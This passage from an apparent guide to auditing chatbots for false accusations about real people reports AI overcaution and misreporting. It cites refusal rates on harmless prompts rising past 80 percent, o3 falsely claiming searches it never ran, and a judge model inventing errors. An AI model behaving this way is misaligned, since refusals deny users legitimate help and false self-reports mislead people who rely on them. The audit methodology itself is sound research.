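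Later work has moved towards party policy. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the German and Dutch national elections of 2025. It scored how well each model represented a party's position on an issue, which shows little about whether the model would falsely accuse a candidate of bribery. No later election audit appears to have published a separate rate of false accusations against candidates.

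### Leading questions about private people

Most private people, unlike candidates, have no public record against which a model can check a false premise, so a leading question about them may be harder to reject. The developers of Apertus, the open Swiss model, tested this before they released version 1.5 in October 2026. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary situation in which a user looks for information about a real person and gets an answer that is partly wrong and damaging.

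In the first of two tests, they used a two-stage prompt involving a nonexistent lawsuit. In the second, they looked for biographies with enough correct detail to identify a private person but false statements about that person's life. These biographies are particularly harmful because the correct details show whom the false statements are about. They ran both tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, which they wrote in Cyrillic script, as a language with little training text.

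Results varied by language and by name, but the models refused most requests. They rejected the lawsuit almost every time in every language except Serbian. Xu and colleagues found the same exception in a separate test of health advice, which used questions that assumed a harmful claim was true. In the other four languages, the models consistently warned that the advice was harmful. The models may therefore be worse at rejecting false premises in general when questioned in Serbian.

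The refusals need careful interpretation because these models refuse often. On a set of prompts designed to reveal unnecessary refusals, the smaller model refused 3.6 percent after the first stage of its later training and 81.5 percent by the end. For the larger model, the figure rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues consider only the trend meaningful. Still, a model this cautious might decline to write about private people without being any better at telling true claims from false ones.

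The developers don't report the number of names, the failure rate, the number of prompts and repetitions, the exact wording, or how often the models accepted the lawsuit in Serbian. They say the models refused in "the vast majority" of cases, which could mean 80 percent or 99 percent. They also say the models improve on other widely used open models, but give no results for those models. If they had published the counts for each language, this would have been the closest thing to a public rate for private people.

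### How language changes the result

The Bing audit gives counts for three languages, but they cover all errors, not only accusations. The last column is calculated from those counts and excludes the evasive answers.

| Language | Labelled answers | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error | Errors among answers that were not evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
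| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |

As a share of all responses, errors were only slightly more common in French than in English. But Bing avoided more than half of the French questions. When it did answer, its error rate in French was about the same as in German and twice as high as in English.

Another possible reason is that Swiss elections were harder for Bing. Switzerland was the only place where the researchers asked questions in French, and Bing evaded 51 percent of all questions there, compared with 31 percent in Bavaria and 16 percent in Hesse. To isolate the effect of language, an auditor has to ask about the same people in every language and compare the answers person by person.

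A company's filters can also differ by language, and findings about those differences can be out of date within months. Stanusch and colleagues sent Copilot 100 election questions in ten languages, twice each, in 2024. Copilot blocked 93 percent of the questions about the European Parliament election in English and 23 percent in Greek. English was the most heavily blocked of the ten languages, although Bing had been least evasive in English when it was audited in three languages a year earlier. When the researchers repeated 50 of the questions three months later, the blocking rate had fallen from 90 to 30 percent in English and from 80 to 28 percent in Polish.

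Translations need checking too. Stanusch and colleagues used Google Translate and had native speakers correct the results. In an audit of accusations, the main danger is a translation that makes a question more accusatory, for example by turning "any controversies" into "the scandals". A name written in another script may also match more or fewer people than the original spelling.

### Programming interface or consumer product

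The two AlgorithmWatch studies show the practical trade-off between testing a public website and testing an API. The Bing audit used the public website and had to abandon three quarters of its prompts. The 2024 study used Gemini's API and collected more than a hundred thousand answers in two weeks. But an API and a website that share a model name can differ in almost every other way.

| | Through the API | On the website or app |
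|---|---|---|
| Model | The auditor selects it | The company may select it for each question |
| System prompt (instructions the model receives before the question) | The auditor's own, or none | The company's, which outsiders usually can't see in full |
| Web search | Often off unless the auditor turns it on | Often on |
| Memory and account history | None unless the auditor sends it | May shape answers for logged-in users |
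| Location | Usually that of the auditor's server, if it matters at all | Can affect search results and the language of the page |
| Extra filters | May be missing | May block a name or a topic |

When AlgorithmWatch asked Google for comment on the 2024 study, the company objected that people normally use Gemini through its app or website. It said that nobody could have reproduced the API answers there, and that Gemini had blocked election questions as intended in Google's own tests. Stanusch and colleagues found independent support for this the same year, when they tested Gemini's website with questions about the European and US elections and it answered only 2 percent of them. AlgorithmWatch's questions were about the German state elections, but many of the Gemini answers it collected would probably not have appeared on the website either. They still matter to anyone who uses an app that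 another company has built on the API.

ChatGPT and the API can even use different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a program called a router sent each ChatGPT question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how difficult the question looked and what the user asked for. Users who reached their limit got a smaller version. Developers using the API could choose a reasoning model themselves. On real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 11.6 percent of the fast model's responses and 4.8 percent of the reasoning model's. An auditor who tested only the reasoning model would have missed the higher error rate that many users experienced.

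The software around a model can make an even larger difference on some tasks. Forlini reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a general reasoning test, with a powerful set of tools and 63 percent with the test's standard set. The test doesn't involve biographies, but the gap shows how little readers can learn about the conditions of a test from the model's name. OpenAI also acknowledges that its published scores come from the best possible conditions and may differ slightly from what most ChatGPT users get.

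It makes sense to measure the main rate on the consumer product with its default settings. The Bing audit left the conversation style on the default, "Balanced". Microsoft later recommended the stricter "Precise" style for sensitive subjects, but the site still opened in "Balanced", so most people probably used it. The researchers opened a new browser for every question, used residential internet addresses in Switzerland and Germany, and set the language and country to match. Stanusch and colleagues similarly recommend a private window, a new conversation and, where the site allows it, no login.

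Testing in a clean browser makes answers comparable, but it shows what a first-time visitor would see. Many real users log in and have months of stored conversations. Auditors can use sock puppet accounts with different histories to test whether a user's history changes the answers.

An API is still useful for experiments that need thousands of answers, such as comparing ten wordings. The auditor should then put some of the same questions to the website. False accusations are too rare for a few hundred answers to show that the API and the website produce them at the same rate, but abstentions are common enough to compare. If the model describes 80 percent of the dentists through the API but 30 percent on the website, the API's rate of false accusations can't stand in for the website's.

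### What web search fixes and what it breaks

Web search is probably the most important difference between the two routes. OpenAI noted in its GPT-5 system card that ChatGPT had browsing on by default, while many API requests did not use it. The company therefore tested its models with and without browsing. Browsing had a large effect on the results for biographies of notable people. The figures without browsing come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

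| Model | False claims without browsing | False claims with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors for the first four models and more for o4-mini. Without browsing, o4-mini had a much higher error rate than o3, but with browsing its rate was slightly lower. An auditor who compared the two through an API without search would have wrongly concluded that o4-mini makes more errors than o3 in a product that searches.

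The web has many reliable pages about the notable people in this test. A search for a dentist with no press coverage may return only her practice's website, or pages about someone else, so the improvement could be much smaller for her. OpenAI's newer system card, for GPT-6 Astra, does not include this comparison, so it does not settle the question.

Search can also introduce errors that a model working from memory would not make. In the Bing audit, 74 of the 190 citations of the Swiss public broadcaster SRF appeared in answers that contained a factual error, although SRF's own information was correct. A false accusation is more convincing when it links to a broadcaster, and it then harms the broadcaster as well. When the researchers asked again after the elections about corruption allegations against candidates, some answers listed the researchers' own warning, an AlgorithmWatch press release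 about Bing's errors, as a source. Bing also cited Jonathan Turley's article about the false accusation against him.

The leading question may be part of the cause. Bing turned each question into a search query, and a question about corruption presumably produced a search for corruption, which favours pages about scandals whether or not they involve the person named. When the product displays its search query, an auditor should save it along with the links, as the Bing researchers did.

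The results a search returns matter as much as whether the search runs. Peters and colleagues gave their three models prepared passages instead of live search results and scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and suitable caution. In the German tests, the average score was 97 percent when the passage was clear. It fell to 86 percent when the relevant passage was missing, 85 percent when it was vague and 80 percent when another passage contradicted it. Mixing the right passage with irrelevant ones made almost no difference. For a named person, a missing or vague passage resembles a thin public record, and a contradictory one resembles a page about a namesake. If the pattern also holds for biographies, search would help least with people who have thin public records or namesakes, and they seem the most exposed to false claims.

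Sometimes the search fails altogether. When OpenAI disabled its models' browsing tools or made them return errors, 61 percent of o3's answers and 11 percent of gpt-5-thinking's misrepresented what the model had done. In an audit, then, a sentence such as "I searched the web and found two lawsuits" does not prove that the model searched. Displayed links are better evidence, and answers without any belong in a separate group.

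If a product lets users turn search off, the auditor can ask about each person with search on and with it off. An accusation that appears only with search on probably comes from a web page or a misreading of one, and the saved links can help the auditor tell which. An accusation that appears only with search off is probably the model's own guess, which the search results had been correcting. Answers can vary by chance, so the auditor needs to repeat the questions in both conditions.

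## Judging whether a claim is false, harmful and about the right person

Labellers apply the auditor's definition to the model's answers, and it helps if they record separately whether each claim is false, whether it is harmful and whether it is about the right person. If two labellers only mark answers as "harmful" or "fine" and their labels differ, nobody can tell whether they disagreed about the facts, the harm or the identity.

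### Splitting an answer into claims

A single sentence can contain both true and false statements, so Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each convey one piece of information. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A model first split the text into facts, human labellers revised the result, and other labellers compared each fact with Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts, and 40 percent of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

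Suppose a chatbot writes this about Jane Roe, the invented dentist: "Jane Roe is a dentist in Leeds who qualified in 2009. In 2021 the dental regulator suspended her for billing patients for treatment they never had."

| Claim | Damaging? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She is a dentist | No | Supported |
| She works in Leeds | No | Supported |
| She qualified in 2009 | No | Supported |
| The regulator suspended her | Yes | Contradicted |
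| The suspension came in 2021 | Only with the claim above | Contradicted |
| She billed patients for treatment they never had | Yes | No evidence found |

A FActScore is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts, here 3/6 or 50 percent. An answer that got her birthday, university and hobby wrong could score the same, because the method gives every fact equal weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, does too. An audit of accusations therefore splits answers into facts in the same way but doesn't use the score.

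Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have one biography checked in full. At that price, checking 9,000 answers would cost $36,000, so the labellers should search for evidence only on the damaging claims.

Splitting a sentence into claims can change its meaning. Each claim has to keep its negations and attributions, so "A blog falsely reported that the regulator had suspended her" must not become "the regulator had suspended her". The links between claims also matter, because two true facts can form a false statement when the word "because" joins them (Chiang and Lee, 2024, *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*). If an answer states that Roe closed her practice because patients had complained, the labeller should list the reason for the closure as a separate claim.

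### Supported, contradicted, or no evidence found

Each damaging claim gets one of three labels. "Supported" means a reliable source makes the same claim about the same person. "Contradicted" means a source rules the claim out, such as a complete list of suspensions that does not include Roe. "No evidence found" means the labeller searched in the agreed places and found no source that supports or contradicts the claim.

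Min and colleagues used one label, "not supported", for both of the last two. When they re-examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI with that label, Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. For another seven, the page lacked something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. The labellers had mislabelled three, typically because the information was not on the person's own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* was mentioned on the newspaper's page instead. The remaining seven had various problems, such as subjective wording.

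If labellers can miss true facts about people with Wikipedia pages, they will probably miss more about private people. How much an empty search proves depends on how likely the search was to find a true accusation:

chance that the claim is true after an empty search = t(1 − d) / [t(1 − d) + (1 − t)]

Here t is the chance that the claim was true before the search, and d is the chance that the search would have found evidence if the claim was true. Suppose t is 10 percent. For a senator, whose conviction would make the news, d might be 95 percent, and an empty search reduces the chance to 0.6 percent. For a bus driver, d might be 30 percent, and the chance falls only to 7 percent.

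An auditor can estimate d, the share of real convictions that researchers find, by adding people with documented convictions to the list the researchers check, without telling them who those people are. If the researchers find only nine of 30 convictions, then finding no record for someone else is weak evidence that the person has no conviction.

### Where to look for evidence

Court records are most useful when the accusation is specific. If an answer includes a court, a year and an offence, the labeller may be able to rule the accusation out by asking a clerk or searching a database. If it only mentions "a fraud conviction", the labeller would have to search the records of every court where the person might have stood trial. Some records are sealed or exist only on paper. A matching name may also belong to someone else, so the labeller should compare a date of birth, address or middle name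 before accepting a record as support.

Labellers also need to open every source the chatbot cites. In the PerplexityAI biographies, 36.0 percent of supported sentences and 37.6 percent of unsupported ones had citations, so a citation was almost no guide to accuracy. A cited court case may not even exist. Henderson and colleagues mention a US judge who sanctioned a lawyer in 2023 for citing nonexistent cases from ChatGPT. For each source, the labeller can record whether it exists, whether it mentions the person, and whether it makes, reports or denies the accusation.

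The subject of a claim is sometimes the best source on whether it is true. Mark Lemley could say that no court had found him liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Reuben Binns did not recall speaking to the website that quoted him, which nobody else could easily confirm. However, anyone could check that he and Edwards were right about his university. People also deny true accusations, so a denial alone shouldn't change a claim's label from "no evidence found" to "contradicted". The label can change if the subject provides an official certificate or disproves a detail the accusation depends on. Otherwise, the auditor can record the denial next to the label.

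### Reporting a lower and an upper bound

The three labels give a range rather than a single rate. Suppose 75 of 20,000 answers each contain one damaging claim about the right person. The labellers find support for 15 claims, evidence against 24, and no evidence either way for 36.

- The lower bound counts only the contradicted claims: 24/20,000 = 0.12 percent.
- The upper bound adds those with no evidence: (24 + 36)/20,000 = 0.30 percent.

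The true figure for these answers lies between the two if the labels are right and the labellers missed no accusations. The range does not include sampling error, which the auditor has to calculate separately.

The gap between the two bounds will usually be wider for private people, which can distort comparisons. If a chatbot invents convictions equally often for politicians and bus drivers, the lower bound will probably be higher for politicians, because more sources are available to contradict the claims. An auditor who compares the two groups should show both bounds for each.

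### The Battle case

A labeller who checks every fact but overlooks whom it is about can miss a false accusation. Jeffery Battle is a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor who calls himself "The Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled slightly differently, is a convict who tried to join the Taliban shortly after the September 11, 2001 attacks. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing search engine presented them as one person. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* quotes a summary that introduced the professor and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Eugene Volokh ran the search himself and confirmed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* that Bing combined the two men at least some of the time.

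Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023, without a lawyer. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* puts his claim at $25 million. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland found that Battle, who had held a Microsoft account since December 2003, had accepted terms that required arbitration. The judge ordered the parties to arbitrate and paused the lawsuit without deciding whether Bing had defamed him. No result of the arbitration appears to be public.

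Each main statement in the summary was true of one of the men, so a labeller who checked the statements one at a time could have marked them all "supported". Volokh noted in an interview that an ordinary search, unlike Bing's summary, might have shown separate stories about each man, and the user might have realised that they were different people.

Chiang and Lee studied biographies that combine true facts about different people with the same name. When they asked Llama 13B to write about Dick Hanley, it gave the birth year of a swimmer and the death year of an American football figure. Every fact was on Wikipedia, so the biography had a FActScore of 100 percent. They proposed grouping claims by the person a reader without outside knowledge would think they describe, then checking each group against a single real person.

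They tested this on 300 biographies that three models wrote from Wikipedia passages about people with shared names. The new method lowered the share of facts counted as supported from 94.8 to 78.4 percent for Llama 13B, and from 98.3 to 92.1 percent for ChatGPT. Each Llama biography seemed to describe one person, but contained facts about 1.7 people on average. Newer models may do better, but the grouping method doesn't depend on the model.

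### Rules for deciding whom a claim is about

Before reading any answers, the auditor should write a short profile of each subject with details such as job, town, employer and approximate age. The labeller then decides who a reader would think the accusation is about after seeing only the question and the answer.

| Question | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| About the dentist in Leeds | "She served two years for fraud." | About the subject |
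| About the dentist in Leeds | "Jane Roe, a Leeds dentist who once ran a bank in Ohio, served two years for fraud." | About the subject; mark as a shared-name error if the banker exists |
| About the dentist in Leeds | "I found nothing about her. A different Jane Roe, a banker in Ohio, served two years for fraud." | About someone else |
| "Who is Jane Roe?" | "Jane Roe is a banker in Ohio who served two years for fraud." | About someone else |
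| "Who is Jane Roe?" | "Jane Roe served two years for fraud." | Unclear; report separately |

The wording of the question can change the decision. If a user asks about the dentist in Leeds and the answer describes only the Ohio banker, without saying she is a different person, the user may conclude that the dentist used to be a banker. The claim then counts as one about the dentist.

When an answer lists several people called Jane Roe, the labeller should treat each entry as a separate biography. If the banker was convicted of fraud and the dentist wasn't, the conviction is an error only if it appears in the dentist's entry. If the list ends with "Roe was later convicted of fraud" and a reader can't tell which Roe that means, the claim is unclear.

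### Labelling by people

Two people should label each answer independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. None of them should know which product generated the answer or which groups the audit will compare. This is only partly possible because a first name often suggests gender or ethnicity. For the decision about harm, software can replace the name and pronouns with neutral placeholders. Searching for evidence requires the name, so it makes sense to give that job to people who don't judge harm.

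Auditors should publish how often the labellers agreed. Min and colleagues had two people label a tenth of their biographies, and the pairs agreed on 96 percent of labels for InstructGPT, 90 percent for ChatGPT and 88 percent for PerplexityAI. Simple percentages are much less informative when accusations are rare. Suppose two labellers read 1,000 answers. Both flag the same six, and each also flags four that the other passes. They agree on 99.2 percent of the answers, but two people who each flagged 1 percent at random would agree on about 98 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

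κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.992 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026), two labellers achieved a kappa above 0.8, but they only had to decide whether short texts made sense with both human and non-human names. An audit should report agreement on harm, evidence and identity separately, with the raw counts. In the example, the labellers agreed on only six of the 14 answers that either of them flagged.

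### Labelling by a judge model

Large audits often use a judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it does not flag.

A judge needs evidence to check claims against. When ChatGPT checked its own biographies from memory, it marked 90 percent of the facts as supported, while human labellers had found support for 58 percent. With passages from Wikipedia, it marked 65 percent. Min and colleagues came within half a percentage point of the human figure by combining a smaller model with a second method. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but the combination wrongly accepted about as many facts as it wrongly rejected. Errors can't cancel out this way when accusations are rare, because there are far more clean answers to flag wrongly than harmful ones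 to miss.

The judge's form also needs a category for every problem the auditor wants to find. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a judge that checked conversations with a food-ordering chatbot. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220, the judge's notes described 114 problems with orders or confirmations, but it recorded 113 of them under "brand voice" because the form had no suitable category. Those scores also did not affect the final pass or fail result. A judge of accusations needs categories for the wrong person, insinuation and retraction, and the auditor has to make sure the final count uses them.

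Judge models can also invent findings. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find errors planted in academic papers. The model found 21 of 36 in the smaller tests. In six batches of eight papers, it found only 4 of 144 and reported errors that were not there, including a "telepathic squirrel". One of the successful batches had seven papers, so batch size alone seems unlikely to explain the failures. The model had to open the papers from links and may have failed to do so. Whatever the cause, an auditor can guard against invented findings by pasting in one answer at a time, requiring the judge to quote the accusing sentence, and using software to check that the sentence appears in the answer.

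### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, and 300 of them (0.3 percent) contain a fabricated harmful claim. The judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent.

| | Harmful answers | Clean answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 997 | 1,267 |
| Passed | 30 | 98,703 | 98,733 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.27 percent of answers as harmful, more than four times the true rate. Of its 1,267 flags, 997 (79 percent) are false alarms. It wrongly flags only one clean answer in a hundred, but false alarms still outnumber correct flags because there are more than 300 clean answers for every harmful one.

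False positives inflate the per-person rate even more. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of clean answers and its mistakes are independent, it has a 9.6 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of flagging at least one of ten clean answers about someone. The audit would then count nearly a tenth of the people whom the chatbot never accused as accused.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for judge models. If p is the true rate, the judge's flags come from harmful answers that it catches and clean answers that it gets wrong:

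apparent rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01267 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00267 / 0.89 = 0.003, the true rate of 0.3 percent.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty in these estimates in the margin of error. At low rates, even a small error in the estimated specificity can make the result badly wrong. The table keeps the apparent rate at 1.27 percent and changes one estimate at a time.

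| Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% | −0.26% (impossible) |
| 90% | 98.9% | 0.19% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.30% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.41% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.86% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.34% |

An error of ten percentage points in the judge's sensitivity changes the corrected rate less than an error of a tenth of a point in its specificity. Yet if people label 1,000 answers as clean and the judge wrongly flags ten of them, the 95 percent interval for its specificity runs from about 98.2 to 99.5 percent. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.8 percent.

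*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether two comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1 percent and its specificity 96.8 percent. That specificity may be adequate for comparing comments, because similar comments are presumably much more common than invented crimes. If a judge with the same accuracy looked for invented crimes, and 0.3 percent of cases contained one, about 92 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

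The hand-labelled set should contain many more clean answers than harmful ones. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that gives a best ratio of about 25 to one in the example. A random sample would contain over 300 clean answers for each harmful one, so the auditor has to add harmful answers deliberately. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works with such a set, provided that the judge is as accurate on the added answers as on the rest. Some alternatives do not work, such as prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's rate by the average gap between human and judge labels. Lee and colleagues show that its usual form becomes biased when the share of harmful answers in the hand-labelled set differs from that in the audit.

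*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes setting limits on the judge's error rates. For accusations, those limits would have to fix the specificity to within about a tenth of a percentage point. No formula helps when the judge flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues found with the ordering chatbot, because the result is the same whether the chatbot did no harm or the judge missed all of it.

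Lee and colleagues also compare correcting the judge's rate with labelling a random sample of answers by hand and using no judge. By their formula, an auditor who can get only a fixed number of human labels would get a more precise estimate in this example from the random sample. The judge would need a specificity of about 99.8 percent before the correction became more precise.

### Using the judge as a filter

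A judge is more useful for finding the answers that people should read. In the example, reviewers would read all 1,267 flagged answers and confirm 270 accusations. Their review removes the false alarms without an estimate of the judge's specificity. It also prevents an audit from publishing a judge's mistake as a chatbot's accusation.

The reviewers then read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, to estimate how many accusations it missed. If they read 3,000 and find none, the "rule of three" gives an approximate 95 percent upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. That would be at most 99 missed accusations among the 98,733 answers the judge passed. The rate for the whole set of 100,000 would therefore be between 0.27 and 0.37 percent, and people would have read only 4,267 answers. If they read 4,267 random answers without using a judge, they would find about 13 accusations, and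 the range would be wider, roughly 0.18 to 0.52 percent. Both ranges treat the answers as independent and would be wider if the accusations were concentrated on a few people.

Instructions that make the judge flag claims more readily are useful. A reviewer can check a false alarm in a few minutes, but nobody will see a missed accusation unless it is in the random sample.

### Judges that treat groups differently

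A judge's errors can make demographic groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses people in two groups at the same rate of 0.3 percent, and the judge's sensitivity is 90 percent for both. Its specificity is 99 percent for one group and 98.5 percent for the other. The measured rates will be 1.27 percent for the first group and 1.77 percent for the second. If the auditor corrects both rates using a specificity of 99 percent, the second group's corrected rate will be 0.86 percent, almost three times the first group's.

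Fiedler (2026) found this kind of failure when comparing models rather than groups of people in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and 1.09 for another's, where a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. Using the same correction for two models could make the better one look worse, with a margin of error that seemed to rule out a tie.

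No published test appears to have measured whether judges of accusations make more errors about some demographic groups than about others. The nearest evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, who tested how well 12 models recognised people's names in short texts. The models missed unusual names that resemble those of places, companies, diseases, minerals or bacteria 20 to 40 percentage points more often than popular American first names. For example, a model might mistake the Brazilian name Albanir for a reference to Albania. Newer models generally recognised more of the names. A judge that doesn't recognise a name as a person's could overlook an accusation against that person, although the study did not test this.

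Auditors can check whether the judge's errors differ between two groups by giving it the same answer several times, changing only the name and pronouns, and counting how often its label changes. They should also have people review every flagged answer in both groups and a random sample of passed answers from each. Reviewing only the flagged answers would remove the false alarms but would not show whether the judge misses more accusations against one group.

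## How many names and how many repetitions

An auditor who can collect 20,000 answers could ask a chatbot once about each of 20,000 people, or 50 times about each of 400 people. The first design would give a much more precise rate of false accusations, while the second would show more reliably which of the 400 people the chatbot accuses. To choose between them, the auditor needs to know roughly how much answers to the same question vary, and why.

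### Why the same question gets different answers

Much of the variation comes from the random choice of words. An auditor might try to remove it by setting the temperature to zero, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. The model in the earlier example, which had a 2 percent chance of starting an accusation, would never do so at temperature zero, and the audit would find nothing. If the chance were 51 percent, every answer would contain the accusation.

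Many reasoning models do not let users set the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's API returns an error if a request to such a model includes a temperature setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model ignores the setting.

Even at temperature zero, a model's answers to the same prompt can differ, because computers round numbers as they add them and the total can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines explains that servers process several users' requests in one batch, and that the size of the batch affects this order. An answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as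 "New York City", both of which are true. With software that always added in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these rounding differences significantly affect words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but have almost no effect on words with a probability near 0 or 1. So they are probably not the main reason a rare accusation appears in one answer and not the next.

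Web search adds more variation. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) sent the same prompts to four AI search engines up to ten times in succession. The sources of two answers had an average Jaccard index of only 0.32 to 0.43, about as low as for answers from different days. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports an index of 0.78 for two identical queries on ordinary Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Cosmetic changes to the query made the ranked sources in AI Overviews even less alike.

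The sources that AI search engines cite also change over weeks. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examines why these engines cite some pages of a website more than others. Within a two-week period, 63 to 67 percent of the variation between pages was repeatable. Between periods ten weeks apart, the shared variation was 14 percent for ChatGPT, 29 percent for Gemini and zero for Perplexity.

AI answers can draw on different sources and still have similar content. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that AI Overviews covered much the same topics over time, although only 18 percent of the links overlapped. But stability may depend on how much information is available. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that repeated queries about small communities gave less consistent sources than queries about large ones. If the same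 is true of people, an audit of celebrities would overstate how stable a product is for little-known people.

Finally, a company can change a model without telling anyone. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions about the US presidential election to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. It found lasting shifts in the answers on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift coincided with a new version of GPT-4o, but no known update explained the other two. The changes were mild. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to apologise before declining to predict vote shares.

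The shift on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models at once, so an update by one company can't explain all of it. A change in the researchers' own software could in principle have the same effect, which is a good reason for auditors to keep a record of their code too.

### How far identical prompts have diverged

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this variation changes whether an answer is true. In October 2023, the researchers tested Perplexity, Google Bard (now Gemini) and Bing Chat with 28 questions about common Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine. Four people each asked every chatbot all 28 questions at around the same time, from the same university network, and opened a new chat for each question. The researchers compared the 336 responses with answers agreed on beforehand by three members of the team who were experts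 on Russian disinformation. Bard's responses fully matched the experts' answers 73 percent of the time, Perplexity's 64 percent and Bing's 56 percent.

They then compared the four people's results for each chatbot in pairs and counted the questions on which the accuracy labels differed. The share ranged from 3 percent (about one of the 28 questions) for one pair of Perplexity users to 53 percent (about 15 questions) for one pair of Bing users. One person who asked Bard whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas got the answer that it had not, while another got the answer that this was a realistic possibility.

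The 53 percent is the largest difference among the six pairs of Bing users, and it includes changes from "true" to "partially true". Some of the differences may come from inconsistent labelling (Cohen's kappa for accuracy was 0.78) or from personalisation, which the researchers tried to prevent but could not rule out. Four answers per question are also too few to study rare claims. If a chatbot makes a claim in 5 percent of its answers, all four people will miss it 81 percent of the time.

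A test in autumn 2025 used a similar design. According to Ridl, a website about Russian affairs, researchers from Manchester and Bern put each prompt to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok four times, on four computers, and found overt propaganda in 5 percent of the answers. That average does not show how often the four computers got conflicting answers.

The newest measurement suggests that answers are very consistent overall. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, took 15 questions about bird flu from Reddit discussions and sent each one to both models 30 times. They compared the answers using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

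On this scale, however, two texts with unrelated meanings would score about 0.5, not 0. Two long biographies of a dentist would probably score very high if they differed only in whether a court had convicted or acquitted her. A high average therefore does not show that accusations are equally stable, so an auditor still has to count them.

### What repetition finds

Repetition is most useful for finding claims that a chatbot makes only occasionally. If an accusation appears in 5 percent of answers about a person, asking ten times gives a 40 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and asking 50 times gives a 92 percent chance. An audit that asked ten times about each of 100 such people would find the accusations against about 40 of them.

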